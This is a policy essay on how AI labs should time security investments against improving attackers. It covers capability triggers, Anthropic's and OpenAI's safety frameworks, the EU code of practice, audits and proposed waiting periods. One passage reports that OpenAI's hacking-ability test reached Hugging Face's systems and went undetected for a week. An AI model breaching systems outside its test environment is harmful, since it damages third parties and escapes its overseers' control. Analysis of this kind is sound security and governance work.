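A lab has good reasons to delay some spending. It may learn that it needs a different measure or none at all, and it can't get back money spent on a building. Economists treat the right to invest later as an option, which is worth more when uncertainty is greater. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises research that applies this idea to security. In that research, companies that share information about threats reduce their uncertainty, so they have less reason to wait and they invest sooner.

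More productive defences may also be coming, possibly including AI that finds and repairs flaws. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), which extends the Gordon–Loeb model over several periods, finds that the best level of spending falls when a company expects such defences. However, Nevo expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because defenders often have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate with others before using it on critical systems.

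Under the cost formula, having a measure one month earlier costs P × (r + δ + g) / 12, so the lab should wait if the measure would reduce expected losses that month by less than this amount. Suppose an AI monitoring system costs $20 million and loses half its value every year, while the price of an equivalent system also halves. Having it a month earlier costs about $2.5 million. If a theft would cost $2 billion, the system has to cut that month's chance of theft by at least 0.12 percentage points to justify the earlier purchase. A lab with weak monitoring would probably gain that much, but one that already has a good system might not.

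The risk added by waiting is harder to see when a measure has a long lead time. If a lab delays the start of a three-year building project from December 2026 to December 2027, its exposure in 2027 doesn't change, because the building would not have been ready anyway. The extra exposure comes in 2030, when the lab will probably have more valuable models and face stronger attackers. A manager who compares the savings only with this year's risk will delay too often.

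Uncertainty is a better reason to postpone a quick measure than a slow one. A lab that postpones new monitoring can install it within weeks of deciding it's needed, but a new building would take longer. If the lab isn't sure it needs the building, it can pay for the design, the site and a pilot first, which shortens the remaining work for a small part of the full price.

### Using test results as triggers

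Instead of fixing every date in advance, a lab can decide now what test result will make it start a project. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a lab wants a defence ready before open-weight models reach a time horizon H. If the work takes T months and open models trail closed ones by L months, the lab should start when the best closed models reach a horizon of

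H × 2^(−(T − L) / d)

With a 40-hour horizon, an 18-month project and a 5.5-month lag behind closed models, the lab should start when closed models reach 6.3 hours if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, but can wait until they reach 13.5 hours if it doubles every 8 months.

If a security project takes less time than open models take to catch up with closed ones, a lab can wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability and still finish before an open model has it. With a lag of four to seven months, this works for projects of up to about four months. Longer projects have to start earlier, based on a forecast. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for activation falls within the range of the lag, so a lab that waited could finish too late if the lag were only four months. Closed models give this early warning only about attackers who depend on open models.

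A trigger also has to specify the test exactly, including the token budget. In AISI's tests, a trigger set at 6.3 hours would have gone off with the large budget but not the small one. The newest models' time horizons are too uncertain to use as triggers until there are harder tests.

A lab could instead have models attack a frozen copy of its own defences. This would measure the lab's actual risk better than a general hacking test does, but a pass-or-fail result may come too late. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding in every completed run, so a lab that had waited for the first success would have had no warning. A lab would do better to track how many steps each model completes and how much a successful attack costs.

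A test with too few attempts can miss a real danger. If a model can break in 5 percent of the time, 20 attempts have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 60 attempts have a 95 percent chance, so a lab should run many attempts. It should also agree beforehand who will approve the money and which project will start when the trigger for spending is met.

A lab needs one trigger for when attackers get better and another for when its own weights become more attractive to them, because either change can make its defences inadequate. Under the SL5 draft, each lab sets capability thresholds for its own models, and a model that passes them needs SL5 protection. These thresholds account for the weights becoming more attractive, but not for attackers getting better.

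Thiergart and colleagues say that a primary case for SL5 is a lab close to fully automating its AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, while the Task Force aims to have SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If both timelines hold, a model that needs SL5 could arrive before any lab can provide it. The lab would then have to delay the model or protect it with weaker security than the lab's own threshold requires.

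## How do company policies and government rules deal with a rising requirement?

Most company policies and government rules make a lab strengthen its security when its own models become more dangerous, but few clearly require more protection when attackers improve. Suppose a lab releases nothing new for a year. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that the best AI models can complete grows about sixfold in that year, so thieves need less skill to steal the same weights. If the rule depends only on the lab's own models, the lab doesn't have to strengthen its security in response.

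### How Anthropic's ASL-3 standard treats attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that the company first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since. The early versions consisted of promises to apply a stricter set of safeguards to a model if it gained certain dangerous abilities.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed this protection, but it could no longer rule that out, because Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

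The model's abilities triggered Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, but the security it requires depends on attackers' abilities. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It added more than 100 security controls and promised to repeat its risk assessments as often as changing threats required. If the groups ASL-3 covers, such as crime syndicates, get better at attacking, Anthropic has to do more to stay highly protected, even if its models stay the same.

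ASL-3 leaves out states that target Anthropic but covers those that use broad, untargeted techniques, which Anthropic takes to mean techniques without new attack chains. This distinction made sense when new attack chains were rare, but GLM-5.3 has since built them against Firefox for about $1,000 per version. If a state used such a chain against thousands of organisations at once, the attack would be both broad and new, and it's unclear whether ASL-3 covers it.

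Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security requirement in May 2025 because it thought the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk its models posed. Its main worry was that large numbers of people would get dangerous help with weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. That reasoning is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, whose hacking ability would be useful even to a single intelligence service that stole it.

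### What replaced the lists of controls

Anthropic moved away from fixed lists of security requirements in two steps. In October 2024, it replaced the detailed requirements for ASL-3 with broader requirements about results. In February 2026, version 3 of its policy dropped the lists for future models because Anthropic had found them "overly rigid". The policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its models, and which attackers that argument has to cover.

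Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove they were dangerous but undermined any claim that they were safe. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to provide the protection that later thresholds required, and pointed to RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

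Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table shows the parts that concern theft. Another threshold covers sabotage by AI systems.

| A model that can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
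| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on extreme security, and central records of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic recommends that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, so the recommended level of security rises as attackers improve. Its own plan isn't tied to attackers' abilities in this way. Anthropic also says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, so it hasn't promised to meet the rising requirement.

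Anthropic's recommended security level for models that automate research may also be too low. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing a model's weights wouldn't help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe, and says this would probably take roughly SL4. In RAND's scheme, only SL5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL4 would be enough if those states joined a safety regime, because Anthropic wouldn't count members as threats to each other's weights, but no such regime exists yet.

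The policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so a model that is much better at breaking into computers doesn't trigger stronger protection unless it also passes one of the thresholds the policy does have.

### Dates and promises in Anthropic's roadmap

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets target dates of 1 January 2027 for central monitoring of AI development and 1 July for most of a list of security improvements. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets for grading its own progress, not hard commitments.

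These dates don't depend on what attackers can do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A lab could keep that promise while improving attackers made its weights easier to steal each year.

The deadlines for security improvements may also be too late for Anthropic's own models. The company thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens in February, the model that most needs protection will arrive about five months before the improvements are due.

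The latest revision, version 3.4 of July 2026, left the recommended security levels unchanged but adjusted the threshold for automated research and the rules for Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic must now share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. This reduces the number of people who could leak the company's weak points, but also the number who could object if a report understates them.

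Objections matter more now that the policy rests on arguments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The policy does require an external reviewer to examine a risk report if it is heavily redacted and covers models that can automate research. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request a review. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its security works.

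Anthropic has also weakened its promise to wait. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. The new one commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations: when it has a clear lead, or when all its closest competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. It can still choose to pause at other times. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but under the new policy Anthropic's obligation to wait depends on its competitors rather than on whether it can keep out thieves.

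### OpenAI and the delay of Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to what a model can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the framework's risk areas, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has thresholds for hacking. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

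On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra met the Critical threshold. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later but limited the strongest cyber tools to selected testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described.

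The framework made OpenAI act before it was certain, which is valuable, but the delay was too short for the slowest security measures. Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release, though OpenAI may have started the security work earlier. In that time a lab can tighten access, add monitoring and train filters, but it can't move its weights onto an isolated network. In December, outside reviewers still put OpenAI at or just below SL3.

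A security failure can also prompt a lab to act, even when no model has passed a threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks after its test of hacking ability reached Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI had taken a week to discover the intrusion. It used the pause to monitor its AI agents more closely and better isolate its test environments.

OpenAI could also use its hacking threshold as an early warning about attackers. Anyone may be able to download a model like Astra in early 2027, so a Critical rating is also a sign of what thieves may soon have. OpenAI has described using the rating to decide how to protect Astra, but it could also use it to set a date for strengthening the protection of all its other models and research.

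Competitors can affect OpenAI's requirements too. When the company updated the framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A rival's release may make it less harmful to offer customers the same abilities, but it doesn't make OpenAI's weights harder to steal.

### Google DeepMind's framework

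Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links each dangerous ability to a RAND security level (SL). The September 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could greatly help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for one that had substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of an AI research team.

These recommendations may or may not become stricter as attackers improve, depending on how Google DeepMind interprets RAND's security levels. If SL2 means stopping a capable professional who works alone, the required protection grows as AI makes that person more dangerous. If SL2 means the measures RAND listed in 2024, the required protection stays the same. SL2 also looks low for a model with strong hacking skills, because intelligence services want such a model for the zero-days it can find, and SL2 is expected to stop only attackers with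 a budget of about $10,000.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to tying security requirements to attackers. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Each company that signs the code has to name the attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The company also has to consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The code lists security measures, but a company may replace one with another that serves the same purpose. If a listed measure stops working against the named attackers, the company still has to meet its goal of stopping them.

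The code also takes the capability floor into account. A company doesn't have to protect a model's weights under these rules if someone has published the weights of a more capable model. This is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one anyone can download for free. Each strong open-weight release therefore reduces the number of models a lab has to protect, but also makes the remaining ones easier to attack.

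The main weakness of company policies is that companies choose their own security goals. A company that aims to stop only criminals and ordinary insiders can meet its goal without being able to stop an attack by a state.

### The White House Accord and outside auditors

The United States has moved quickly on audits but has not yet decided what the auditors should check. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

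The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows the standards. That is a small problem if the contracts are flexible. It will matter more whether the standards cover theft of model weights at all, and whether they specify which attackers companies must defend against or only list controls.

Governments can also issue warnings. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, did so in June 2026. A government can update a warning as soon as attackers change, but a lab doesn't have to act on it.

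### What other dangerous industries do

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven sets of US security rules, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that such rules need an organisation with the authority and expertise to run them, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained.

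The Accord is incomplete by this measure. It will soon have auditors and may have requirements by February, but because it is voluntary, the government has little power over a company that fails its audit.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches the US could take to AI labs. Their grades are judgements based on the case studies and interviews with experts.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
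|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach includes goals for stopping state attackers, and it is the only one in which the government uses its own break-in tests to help enforce the rules. Under self-regulation, the government could offer labs these tests as voluntary help. The last three approaches depend on voluntary participation, so strict requirements could lead companies to opt out. These voluntary approaches are unlikely to protect a lab that needs to withstand state attackers.

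In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". This again ties protection to the model, because the consequences of a theft depend mostly on what the stolen model can do. But Anthropic also wants regular break-in tests, with reports to a government agency on the types of problem found and the progress of repairs. If the testers use current tools, these tests would show when attackers had overtaken a lab's defences. The proposed law would also require protection against insiders, although Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from employees who can get access to the weights.

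Anthropic would give companies 15 days to report a theft of weights after discovering it, while the EU's code allows five. The shorter deadline is better for security because an intelligence service could find many zero-days with a stolen model in 15 days, and the targets can't prepare until someone tells them.

### A waiting period between models

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

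A 90-day wait gives security useful but short time to catch up. Anthropic's teams needed about three months in spring 2026 to close many ordinary security gaps. A lab could also use the wait to search its own code for vulnerabilities with the new model. But Anthropic's prototype of an isolated network took nearly six months, and even a lab that has prepared for SL5 may need up to six months to activate it.

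The wait also wouldn't protect the model that triggers it, because the lab already has that model's weights and a thief could steal them on the first day. Meanwhile, attackers' tools would keep improving, because open-weight developers would still be catching up with models that are already public. At the 4.7-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow by about half in 90 days.

Repeated waits would help more than a single one. Suppose a lab produces a much stronger model every five months, and a 90-day wait lengthens that interval to eight months. During an 18-month security project, the lab would get two new models instead of three. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

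Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for established companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because a large lab can spread the cost of a secure data centre over billions of dollars in revenue and a newer rival can't. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict security rules could keep small firms out.

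Anthropic's June proposals would exempt small firms by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A growing challenger would still face the full cost of complying once it passed these limits. The objection that the rules would benefit Anthropic is weaker against the waiting period, which would most hurt the company with the strongest model. Even if Anthropic would benefit, a lab that can't stop a state's hackers still needs better security.

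### Lists of controls or goals based on attackers?

Auditors can check a fixed list of requirements fairly easily. According to Anthropic, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that ASL-3 called for. An auditor can confirm that share from a staff list, but it would still meet the requirement if attackers had become ten times as capable since the range was set.

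Lists of controls can go out of date within months. About six months after a presidential order set deadlines for replacing government encryption, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. A government can correct a deadline with a notice, but changing a list of controls written into law may require another law.

A goal based on attackers stays current but is much harder to audit. Suppose a lab claims that a crime syndicate would succeed less than 10 percent of the time. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to fail 29 times in a row. If each test cost as much as a full OC3 operation, up to $1 million, the audit could cost $29 million. Showing that the chance was below 1 percent would take 299 failures. These counts also assume that the attempts are independent, but the same testers tend to repeat the same ideas.

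AI makes the technical part of such an audit cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in on AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50, so an auditor could afford hundreds of attempts on a copy of a lab's defences. The auditor would still need people to test whether an employee would take a bribe or a guard would let a stranger in.

The best rule would probably combine a goal that names the attackers a lab must withstand with a list of items for auditors to check, as the EU's code partly does. The list would also need an expiry date. If an auditor certified in December 2026 that a lab could stop crime syndicates, the certificate might last six months, long enough for the time horizon of the best models to grow about 2.4-fold. To renew it, the lab would have to withstand attacks that use the tools available by then. A public body would have to decide what those tools are, so that labs couldn't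 choose weaker ones. AISI and CAISI already do much of the necessary testing.
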